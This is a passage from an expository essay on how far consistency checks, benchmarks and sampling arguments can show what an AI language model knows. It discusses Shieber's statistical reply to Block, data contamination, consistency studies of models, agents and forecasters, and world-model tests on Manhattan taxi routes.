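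Shieber treats conversation in the same way. A system has the general ability if it would reply sensibly to more than, say, half of all the sequences of remarks that a judge could make, including those that nobody will ever try. The standard has to be below 100 per cent because people also give the occasional senseless reply. The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the system if it replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. A system without the general ability can pass only if the sample happens to contain an unusually large share of sequences it can handle.

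Let a be the fraction that defines the ability and b the pass mark. Shieber uses a standard result about random samples to show that the chance of such a lucky pass is less than

e^(−ck), where c = (b − a)² / (2(1 − a))

With a = 1/2 and b = 3/4, c is (1/4)² ÷ 1 = 0.0625.

| Number of tests, k | Upper bound on the chance of a lucky pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 500 |
| 300 | about 7 in 10^9 |
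| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^27 |

In both papers, Shieber puts the chance of a lucky pass with 300 tests at 1 in 10^10, and adds that we should expect none even if we tested as many systems as there are people. His formula actually implies that several dozen could occur among eight billion systems. His conclusion still holds despite this error, because the formula gives only a loose upper limit. A tighter bound puts the chance below 1 in 10^17 for a system that replies sensibly exactly half the time.

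The exact thresholds do not matter either, as long as there is a gap between them. If we require the ability to cover 80 per cent of sequences and set the pass mark at 90, then c falls to 0.025, and 2,500 tests give the same assurance that 1,000 gave before.

The argument so far rules out luck, such as monkeys who happen to type good replies, but not Block's table, which has the general ability because it can reply sensibly to everything. Shieber addresses the table by considering its size. Storing replies to the questions a judge actually asks takes memory in proportion to their length. But the sampling argument shows that the system can also handle most of the questions the judge could have asked, and the number of those grows exponentially with length. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of likely passages.

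The universe limits how much any machine could memorise. Shieber first supposes that every region 10^−35 metres across could store one bit, because physicists expect that storing information more densely would create a black hole. The part of the universe that could have affected us would then hold about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. A better estimate, from the physics of gravity, is about 10^120 bits. This limit holds however finely matter can be divided, so it rules out Block's suggestion that his machine might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible.

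The logarithm of 10^200 to base 2 is about 670, so a table with 10^200 entries could cover passages of up to roughly 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate. It would cover very few longer passages. There are about 10^301 likely passages of 1,000 characters, and the table would have a reply to at most one in 10^101 of them. Even if the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, the table could cover passages of only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of talk.

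Block had considered a similar proposal, that his opponents could require a system to reply sensibly without needing exponential resources. He answered that they would then be conceding his point, because this requirement places a condition on what happens inside the system. Shieber does not deny this, but he shows that a test using only questions and answers can provide evidence about that inner condition, once we know something about the system's physical limits. A long series of passes on randomly chosen conversations shows that the system is not reciting from a complete list.

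### What the reply leaves open

Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and accepts that some other argument against the test might succeed. If a system passes without luck or an exhaustive table of answers, it must have some compact way of producing sensible replies, which could be understanding or a set of shortcuts.

Block had also considered this, and suggested a hybrid of a fairly small table and a "bag of tricks" like the one in Joseph Weizenbaum's program of 1966, which imitated a psychiatrist. The program searched for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Although it needed only about 200 lines of code, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities.

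McDermott objected in 2013 that no one had found tricks that shrink the table significantly and still leave a machine that could pass. He thought this would require solving the hard problems of language and reasoning, and that "tricks" would then be just a disparaging name for programming. Language models now converse sensibly and fit on ordinary computer hardware, so compact methods exist. People still dispute whether these methods amount to understanding, and Shieber's argument cannot settle that.

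The gap is wider for a consistency check than for a conversation. A model needs almost no memory to pass a football check if it answers 50 per cent to every question. If we applied Shieber's formula to its passes, we could conclude with near certainty that the model has a general ability to pass the check, but we would learn nothing about what it knows of football. The formula extends a result from the questions asked to those not asked, but it doesn't make the check more demanding.

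Shieber mentions two other ways a program can pass misleadingly. One is the "cooked demo", in which a questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive to anyone who doesn't know how the questioner chose the topics. The other is a relay, in which a six-line program can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves. A model that can search the web during a test could pass misleadingly in a similar way, by finding an answer that a person has already written.

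### Questions the model has seen before

Millière and Buckner observe that GPT-4 can look like a real version of Block's thought experiment. Its developer trained it on a large share of the internet, probably trillions of tokens, including a vast number of questions with their answers. Neural networks can also memorise a great deal. In one experiment they cite, the experimenters assigned labels at random to huge sets of examples, and networks still learned the labels even though there was no rule to learn.

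No existing model could store a reply to every possible question. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. By Shieber's estimate, that is enough to cover every likely English passage of up to about 44 characters, which is shorter than most exam questions. But a model could still pass a test if it had stored replies to just the questions that testers ask.

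Data contamination occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. Millière and Buckner compare a model trained on such data to a student who finds the answer key online and reproduces it without understanding. They propose treating memory lookup as the default explanation of a model's success, which researchers must then try to refute. They do not think memory lookup fully explains that success, and much of the evidence for their view comes from examining the models' internal workings.

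Contamination undermines Shieber's formula, which assumes that the tester draws each question independently and at random from the whole space. Suppose that a model answers only 30 per cent of fresh questions correctly, so that it falls well short of the general ability. Suppose also that it gets 90 per cent right when the question has leaked, and that 80 per cent of the test has leaked. Its expected score is

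0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent

which is above the pass mark of 75. On a test of 1,000 such questions it would almost certainly pass, although the formula puts the chance at 1 in 10^27. A longer test of the same kind makes the mistaken pass more likely, because the score settles ever more firmly at 78 per cent.

No one can draw questions at random from everything a person might ask. Benchmark designers choose their questions, often from exams or textbooks, and may unintentionally favour familiar topics. Even questions that have never leaked can closely resemble some that have. Shieber notes that a judge who chooses each question based on earlier answers can, in theory, expose a weak system much faster than random sampling would. A fixed, public set of questions lacks this advantage and can end up in the next model's training data.

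If a model passes every question in a random sample, we can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If it fails a proportion q of the questions in some population, the chance that it passes all n questions drawn at random from that population is (1 − q)^n. For n = 300 and q = 1 per cent, this is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So if a model passes all 300, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 passes without a failure.

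The limit on the failure rate applies only to the population from which the questions came. Suppose the 300 questions were standard textbook problems, but a fifth of the problems people bring to the model are unusual variations, and it gets half of those wrong. Its failure rate in use will be about 10 per cent, even though the test contained no errors. If the tester asks the model the same question 300 times, the result limits the failure rate on that question alone. If each of the 300 passes is a consistency check, the limit applies to consistency violations, not wrong answers.

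### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that deals with some of these problems. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the details of the picture but are supposed to require the same skill. The researchers wrote new questions and keep 432 of them private to reduce the risk that they will leak into training data.

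Eighteen models answered every question six times, without access to the web or other tools. From these answers Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model was right on a single try. They also estimated how often it would be right every time if it answered all four questions in a family four times each, which makes 16 answers in all. The five models that did best by this stricter standard were:

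| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 85.8% |

Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 per cent on a single try, 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but fell 29.4 points behind under the stricter standard.

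The averages also show that the errors were not spread evenly. If each answer had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the top five would have got all 16 right about 60 per cent of the time. They did so 86 per cent of the time because their errors clustered on particular questions. A model might get one of these questions wrong on every attempt but most other questions right on every attempt.

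Errors clustered much less by family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a perfect record in 80.5 per cent of families, compared with the 77.4 per cent expected if its failures on the four questions in a family had been unrelated. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. Kelly and colleagues reason that a model that lacked a skill would tend to fail several questions that required it, so they attribute most of the failures to unreliable use of skills that the models have. This is reasonable, but it depends on the researchers' judgement that all four questions test the same skill.

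The rates do not apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of mostly earlier models had answered it wrong at least once in four attempts. This selection probably makes a model look worse than it is on ordinary questions, whereas a leaked benchmark makes it look better than it is on fresh ones.

It is also unclear how people would do by the stricter standard, because no one gave them the variants or asked them the same question again. Four people tried each original question once, and on the questions in the final benchmark they were right 90.8 per cent of the time. This figure is inflated because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of the four solved. If people make careless mistakes about as often on later attempts as on the first, many of them would also miss a perfect 16, so a model's failure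 to reach it is weak evidence that the model does not understand the task.

Memorised answers seem to explain only a small part of the errors. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models they tested, sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73 per cent to misperceived images and 8 per cent to answering a more familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the riddle's key condition. We would expect this second group of errors from a system that recites. The correct answers are evidence against simple recitation, since the researchers wrote new questions and kept them private, so no model could have memorised the answers.

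The 16 correct answers in a perfect record for one family come from only four different questions, so they are much weaker evidence than correct answers to 16 different questions would be. If a model reliably answers four questions drawn at random from a larger population, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it would be unreliable on less than about 53 per cent of the rest. In one spatial reasoning family, for example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions produced only 11 wrong answers in 324. A tester who had written only those three would have concluded that nearly every model could solve that kind of problem.

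## Answers that are consistent and wrong

A model can pass every consistency check a tester sets and still be wrong about the subject. But mathematicians have worked out what passing proves for one kind of check, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld presented in 1990 as a way to test computer programs.

### What passing proves about a linear function

Suppose a program takes a string of n bits (zeros and ones) and returns a single bit. To add two strings, we add them position by position and drop any carry, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For example, 100 + 110 = 010. A function f is linear if, for all strings x and y,

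f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

Parity is a linear function. A string's parity is 1 if it has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, 100 has parity 1 and 110 has parity 0. Their bitwise sum modulo 2 is 010, which has parity 1, the sum of their parities.

The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and rejects the program if the outputs for x and y don't add up to the output for x + y. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if a program differs from every linear function on more than a fraction δ of all strings, each round of the test rejects it with probability at least 2δ/9. A different proof raises that figure to δ. If a program passes 300 random rounds in a row, the bound for passes without a failure then gives 95 per cent confidence that it agrees with some linear function on about 99 per cent of strings.

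The proof treats the program's outputs as votes. If f is linear, then f(x) = f(y) + f(x + y) for every y, so each y gives one vote on what f(x) should be. Let g(x) be the value with the most votes. If f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the votes differ from f(x), and each of those votes corresponds to a round the program would fail. The program therefore cannot differ from g on many strings without failing often. The rest of the proof shows that g is linear whenever the program fails rarely enough. One step, which *Linearity Testing*, another set of lecture notes, calls surprising, shows that if the program fails 5 per cent of rounds on average, the winning value has at least 90 per cent of the votes for every string, even those on which the program is wrong.

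Suppose a programmer wants to compute parity, but a bug makes the program return 0 for every string. The program passes every round because 0 + 0 = 0. The guarantee holds, since a function that always returns 0 is linear, but the program gives the wrong answer for half of all strings. There is one linear function for each choice of which positions to count. For strings of 20 bits, there are 2²⁰ such functions, or just over a million, and the test cannot distinguish parity from any of the others.

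Working out a few correct answers by hand would expose the faulty program. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so the program has an even chance of getting the parity of a random string wrong. Its chance of getting ten such strings right is about one in a thousand. Without the linearity test, ten correct outputs would be little evidence about the other million strings. The tester therefore still needs some ground truth, but far less than without the consistency check.

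Ten known answers are enough to distinguish parity from its alternatives because the alternatives are all very different. In most subjects, the alternatives can be much closer. Two consistent accounts of a disease may differ in a single detail, such as the dose of a drug, and a tester could check many known facts without noticing the difference.

### The search for what a model knows

AI researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to use consistency to discover what a model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It trains a small classifier on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The model reads each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". The classifier gives the two versions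 probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and its training reduces

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

along with a second term, which discourages it from giving 0.5 to both. Nobody tells the classifier which answers are correct. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth is consistent across negation in a way that few other features of a model are likely to be.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement too. Suppose the classifier responds only to whether a question mentions an animal. It gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of questions that do, and the reverse for all other questions. The two numbers always sum to one, so the penalty is zero, even though neither number depends on which answer is true. For 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments of 1s and 0s are perfectly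 consistent in this sense, and only one of them is correct on every question.

The proof does not show whether training would ever settle on such a useless feature, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In some settings, the classifiers predicted another prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expected part of the problem to persist in other methods, because a model can simulate a character, and it is hard to distinguish what the model knows from what the character would believe. A character with false but carefully worked-out opinions would be as consistent as an expert.

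### When agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have long argued about this, because some of them hold that a person's beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections to that view. One is that coherence is internal to a set of beliefs, so it is unclear how coherence could be evidence about anything outside the set. The other is that any coherent set has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of a well-written novel, which may be more coherent than reality.

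Yet agreement often persuades us, and sometimes it should. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why in 1946 with the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". An unreliable witness could tell many different false stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several told the same one. The most likely explanation for their agreement is that the story is true.

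Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and two witnesses, each right 80 per cent of the time, both say it is true. Each witness is four times as likely to say this if the claim is true as if it is false. If the witnesses are independent, we multiply the two factors of four, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. If the second witness copies the first, his report adds no evidence, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

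| Two witnesses who agree that a claim is true | Probability that it is |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 0.94 |
| Each right 80% of the time, but the second copies the first half the time | 0.86 |
| The second always copies the first, who is right 80% of the time | 0.80 |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 0.50 |
| Independent, each right 30% of the time | 0.16 |

Some copying weakens the effect of agreement without destroying it, as Olsson also argues. Philosophers long disputed whether agreement is evidence of truth when each witness is right only half the time. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that independent witnesses need no credibility of their own, because enough agreement would leave truth as the only explanation. Lewis had held that they need at least a little. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved Lewis right under the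 usual definitions of independence and credibility. A worthless report multiplies the odds by one, so any number of them leaves the odds unchanged. Huemer later rejected the usual definitions and showed that BonJour's claim is at least not contradictory under others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these definitions are less natural than the standard ones in probability theory.

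The last row of the table is for a trick question that most people get wrong. When sources do worse than chance on a yes-or-no question, their agreement makes the answer less likely to be right.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects and two independent witnesses, each of whom names the culprit only 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the other 99 suspects and both name John, the probability that John did it is about 0.86. But if John looks like the culprit, both witnesses may mistake him for the culprit, so their agreement is weaker evidence that he did it.

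Even when witnesses are honest and independent, more coherent testimony is not always more likely to be true. By one popular measure, two witnesses who agree on a claim are more coherent the less likely the claim was beforehand. Agreement on a claim with a prior of 0.1 counts as five times as coherent as agreement on one with a prior of 0.5. But if the witnesses are right 80 per cent of the time, the first claim ends up with a probability of 0.64 and the second with 0.94. Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, proved that no measure of coherence can avoid every such reversal. More coherent sets of claims may still usually be more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites computer simulations in which this was so for almost all the established measures, and *Why Coherence Matters* proposes a new measure on the ground that it tracks truth particularly well.

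### What kind of witness a model is

These proofs require two reports to be independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, seeing one report doesn't help us predict the other. A model's answers to the same question don't meet this requirement. If the model was trained on text that gives the wrong dose for a drug, it will tend to repeat that dose however the tester words the question, so after seeing the error once, we can predict that we will see it again. The answers are independent only as samples of the model's output. Repeating the question can therefore show us how the model tends to answer, as precisely as we like, but nothing more about the drug.

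Two models can both be right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions but differ in consistency. The first has an 80 per cent chance of being right each time it answers any question, independently of its earlier answers. The second always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer is right for 80 per cent of questions. If we ask each question twice, the first model's two answers match 68 per cent of the time, and when they match, they are right 94 per cent of the time. The second model's answers always match, and they are right 80 per cent of the time. Matching answers are therefore weaker evidence of correctness when they come from the second model, even though it is more consistent.

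Real models fall somewhere between these two. A tester can make the answers more independent by asking questions that draw on different knowledge. A doctor could ask what a patient's symptoms suggest and then, in a fresh conversation, what the blood results suggest. The model could be wrong about the symptoms without making a matching mistake about the blood results. If she asks both questions in the same conversation, the first diagnosis is part of the model's input for the second question, and the model may produce an answer that fits it. Asking a different company's model may help less than a tester would hope because, as Mancoridis and Hitzig note, several studies have found that frontier models often make the same mistakes.

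### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig directly tested whether more consistent models make fewer serious mistakes. They devised 12 generator-evaluator tests and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They scored 3,951 test instances, covering 491 concepts. When a test began from a multiple-choice question, they scored it only if the model had answered that question correctly, so their results mostly concern material that the models could answer questions about correctly.

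The models did very well on some tests and badly on others. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.91 when asked to write a list containing a false attribute and then confirm that it contained one. They averaged −0.08 when asked to give a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. The results were fairly stable when Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 instances five times each. On average, 92 per cent of an instance's runs matched its most common outcome.

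They then compared consistency with a collection of 215 mistakes that models had made in simulated medical conversations and that physicians had confirmed. In one, a patient with heart disease and new chest tightness asks whether the cause is anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms fit anxiety and adds a list of signs that would call for emergency care. The physicians judged that it should have put the urgent safety advice first. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated the share of these mistakes that the model repeated, and related it to the model's consistency and to its accuracy on medical exam questions:

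log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × consistency

They estimated β₂ at 1.116, which means that among models with the same exam accuracy, the more consistent ones repeated more mistakes. A rise of one standard deviation in consistency, 0.21 in their data, multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by e^(1.116 × 0.21), or about 1.26, so a model that repeated half of the mistakes would repeat 56 per cent. They call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistent models for systems that review their own work.

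The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as a separate observation. The analysis has 440 pairs of a model and a concept. If we allow only for similarities between results on the same concept, the probability of such a strong link arising by chance is less than one in a million. But results from the same model are also similar, and when Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for both, the probability rose to 0.036. The link is between models, so the number of models matters more than the number of pairs. In one appendix, they list ten models in the medical analysis, but in another they say they left out Gemini 3 Pro, and 440 is one short of the 441 pairs that nine models and 49 concepts would give. With only nine or ten models, the standard statistical corrections tend to understate the uncertainty, so 0.036 is probably too low.

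When the analysis compared each model only with itself, β₂ fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). There was no longer a clear link between how consistently a model handled a concept and how likely it was to repeat mistakes on it. This is bad news for the doctor, who has one model and would like to use its consistency to decide which of its answers to trust. But the estimate is too rough to exclude a moderate effect in either direction, since its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.80. The score for each concept also seems to rest on only a dozen or so pass-or-fail results, and so much noise could hide a real relationship.

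### Other explanations of the dilemma

A tendency to say yes might explain part of the link between high consistency and mistakes. Ten of the 12 tests end in a yes-or-no question, and in all ten the consistent answer is yes. Even when a model has to write a bad example of a concept, it is then asked whether the example is invalid. A model that always said yes on those ten tests and did no better than guessing on the other two would average 0.83, well above the average of 0.66 in the medical analysis. The same habit could lead a model to agree with a patient who suggests that her chest tightness is anxiety. The models did not say yes to everything, since they did so less than half the time on the test of incomplete reasoning, but some may have said yes more readily than others.

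The test of incomplete reasoning suggests another explanation. Mancoridis and Hitzig recalculated the result without each test in turn, and leaving out this one had the largest effect. The coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.617 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.236). They point out that many of the medical mistakes were also omissions. But a model can fail this test either by overlooking a gap in its reasoning or by giving complete reasoning when told not to and then correctly denying that anything is missing. In their example of a failure, GPT-5 explains why a girl's knee pain points to a particular bone disorder. It mentions her age, her injury and where the knee is tender, then judges that its explanation is complete. A model that is thorough even when told not to be would score as inconsistent on this test, and would probably leave out less when advising patients. The test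 would then measure thoroughness as well as consistency, and the dilemma would be partly an effect of how the test is scored.

The collection of mistakes is also selective, as Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge, so the results do not show how often each model is wrong overall. The study is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its self-consistency, but only weak evidence that consistency itself is harmful.

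### Agents that do the same thing twice

Studies of agents have mostly found that consistency, in the looser sense of working similarly on each attempt, correlates with accuracy. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four agents ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The agents could search for documents, open them and give an answer. Mehta called an agent consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

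| Model | All questions | Consistent | Inconsistent | Only when three runs gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 73.4% |

All four models were much more accurate when they were consistent. Much of the gap arises because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. Mehta controlled for difficulty, measured by the four models' average score on each question. The correlation between the number of different sequences and accuracy then remained substantial for Gemini (−0.49), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and disappeared for Claude (0.01).

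On the hardest questions, consistent behaviour did not indicate success. Agents behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the automatic marking counted 52 of those answers as wrong. Mehta estimates that about 30 per cent of the 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Even allowing for these, more than half of the 61 answers were wrong.

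Because agents often make the same mistake every time, taking a majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only if all three runs agreed worked better. This raised the accuracy of three of the agents to between 87 and 88 per cent, but left between 38 and 46 per cent of questions unanswered. It barely helped Gemini. Claude was the most accurate of the four and varied its methods least, yet 61 per cent of its errors came on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25 per cent of Llama's. The stronger models that took Humanity's First Exam also made many of their errors repeatedly on the same few questions. If this pattern holds generally, repeating a question will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves.

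Which behaviour the tester compares also matters. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. When an agent used much the same sequence of tools on every attempt, 90.2 per cent of its attempts succeeded, against 61.2 per cent when the sequence was less stable. Whether it gave the tools the same inputs each time made no significant difference. An agent can word a search in several ways and still find the email, but if it skips the search, it usually fails. Vague tasks made the sequence less stable and may also have been harder, which could explain some of the difference in success.

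### Forecasters and bookmakers

Consistency in the stricter sense also went with accuracy in a study of forecasting, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same presidential election, someone who bets against both at those odds will profit whichever party wins. The paper treats a model's forecasts as a bookmaker's prices and measures inconsistency by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee without knowing anything about the events. For an event and its opposite, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, the paper's threshold for a violation. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to one, but they give about 0.06, because mistakes near certainty cost a bookmaker more.

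Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to forecasters built on eight models, from a small Llama model to OpenAI's o1-preview, some with a reasoning step and some without. They compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores, the average of the Brier losses described earlier, on questions whose answers became known in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks the correlation was above 0.9, while others gave little indication of accuracy. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always saying 50 per cent, because including them would have inflated the correlation.

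A forecaster that always said 50 per cent would pass seven of the ten checks and fail the three that require multiplying probabilities or adding up the separate ways something can happen. For instance, the chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first, and 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. That check was among those that tracked accuracy best, perhaps because it is hard to pass without thinking about how the events are related. But someone with a complete and coherent set of false beliefs about politics would pass all ten. A bettor would need to know something about politics to profit from that person's forecasts, but could then win a great deal.

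### How both results can hold

The forecasting and medical studies made different comparisons, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters of very different ability, and a more capable model is likely to be better at both probability and predicting events. Mancoridis and Hitzig held exam accuracy constant, which removes much of the effect of ability. The remaining differences in consistency may reflect habits, such as agreeing readily or explaining at length, which can accompany either more mistakes or fewer.

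Consistency can also rise with accuracy across models without helping anyone judge a particular answer. Suppose a weak model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, so it is right half the time and repeats its answer half the time when asked again. The wavering model described earlier is right 80 per cent of the time and repeats its answer 68 per cent of the time. A strong model always repeats its answer and is right about 90 per cent of the time. Ranking the three models by consistency also ranks them correctly by accuracy. But the strong model is equally consistent on every question, so its consistency cannot show which of its answers are wrong.

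If ability explains why consistent forecasters are accurate, then making a forecaster more consistent without improving its ability should not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a system that asks a model several related questions, then adjusts its forecasts so that nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the system was designed to satisfy. They did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Training a model to pass a particular set of checks may therefore remove the correlation with accuracy that made those checks useful.

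## Tests of whether a model carries a subject's rules to new tasks

A model can pass consistency checks on one task while understanding little of the subject. People who understand a subject can apply its rules to tasks they have never practised, and researchers have tested models for this ability in subjects simple enough that every rule can be written down, such as a street map, a board game or the motion of planets.

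### States, rules and prediction

Here, a world model is a set of possible states and the rules for moving between them. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* gives the example of a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on the first. The state is the pad it is on, and the rules include not jumping left from the first pad or right from the fifth. The calls "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both put the frog on the third pad, so anyone with this world model will expect the same possible moves after either sequence. Some researchers look for world models in a network's internal states, but the tests in this section use only behaviour.

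A model can predict well without a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model has recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal next moves in every position, but also shows that a model can come very close to this standard without having learned anything. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full and a move is legal if its column still has room. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of all possible positions.

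Different states often allow the same next move. For instance, the frog can make all three calls from both the second and fourth lily pads, but it can call "left, left" from the fourth but not from the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about such systems, guarantees that some sequence of moves will separate any two states that truly differ. That sequence may be long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference.

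### The two tests

Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this theorem. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, which they set at 1 per cent. The score is the share of pairs for which the test finds no difference.

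The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model separates them correctly. A continuation separates the states if it is valid after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of separating continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of continuations accepted by the model after only one history that actually separate the states.

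The compression and distinction tests are both consistency checks whose rules come from a known structure. In the compression test, if two histories end in the same state, the model must accept the same continuations after each. The tester needs to know the rules to find such histories, but can then compare the model's answers with one another. The distinction test also scores the answers against the truth.

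A model that has not learned the rules could easily pass either test alone. The random Connect Four program, for example, accepts every continuation after every history, so it would get a perfect compression score but zero recall on the distinction test.

### The taxi study of 2024

Vafa and colleagues used these tests on networks they had trained to give directions in Manhattan. They took pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them over a map with 4,580 intersections. The networks received each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but never received the map. The researchers trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after randomly changing the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

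The networks gave good directions. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid for journeys they had not seen, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. The two new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
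| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks could tell different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently.

The researchers then tried to draw the street map implied by this network's directions. They had the network plan 6,400 journeys and used an algorithm that added a false street only when a journey could not otherwise be drawn. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers above others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they inserted random errors into correct journeys at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those journeys was much closer to the real one than the network's map was.

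Detours also made the networks' journeys less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With 10 per cent of turns replaced, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network still completed 74 per cent of journeys when three-quarters of its turns were replaced, but only 51 per cent when each replacement was the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

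Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose language models. They used puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seatings that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

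### Whether the taxi network had the wrong map

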